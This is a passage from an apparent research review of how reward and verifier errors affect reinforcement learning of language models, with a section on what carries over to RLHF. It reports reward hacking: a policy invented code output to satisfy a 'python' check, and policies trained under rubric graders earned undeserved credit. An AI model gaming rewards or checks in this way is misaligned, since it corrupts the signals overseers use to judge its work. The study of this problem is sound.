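| Accepting any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any response containing "python" | Collapse |

The policy could add "Certainly" to a correct solution without harm, but to earn the "python" reward it began writing code and inventing the output, which ruined its arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

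Using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. These results show most clearly that reward errors alone can cause a plateau and that better feedback can remove it. However, the flawed verifier soon accepted nearly every response, so its reward also leveled off, unlike the reward in the GLM4 run.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, varied only the grader, on tasks closer to preference feedback. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models scored the results. On hard medical questions, the graders Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the stronger models about equally well (0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1), but Gemma produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter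 policies, while Qwen3 8B produced one worse than the untrained model. Very inaccurate graders could also do harm, but agreement with the stronger models was an unreliable way to choose among the rest.

A more accurate grader can reduce reward exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders, one that agreed with a panel of judges 76% to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. Policies trained with the better grader earned less undeserved credit, but they still earned some throughout training.

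Learned rewards sometimes beat automatic checks. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained with a model that judged each step of a solution averaged 41.1% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 38% for one trained with a check of the final answer. The step-by-step judgments gave more detailed feedback, which may have outweighed their errors. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) found that results kept improving with more data under a learned reward but became unstable and eventually declined under a rule-based one. Automatic checks can also be wrong, since simple rules can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

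### What carries over to preference feedback

The difference between random and systematic errors probably applies to RLHF too, since Gao and colleagues' analysis of reward models suggested the same. Training settings probably also matter in RLHF, so a plateau under one set of settings does not prove that the reward model or the policy has reached its limit.

These numbers do not apply to training on human preferences, because the ceiling of about 65% describes one model on one collection of mathematics problems, and no one has measured an equivalent ceiling for human preference. A policy trained on mathematics can also keep learning from rare correct answers, whereas open-ended requests often have many acceptable answers and no clear threshold for success.

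The S-curve can mislead in RLHF because it can only rise. If it is fitted to the proxy reward, it could predict steady progress while people find the answers worse. Fitting it to early scores from a separate judge would still miss any later decline. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward can fall as well as rise, but it relates reward to the policy's distance from its starting point, so a developer would also need to know how quickly the policy moves.
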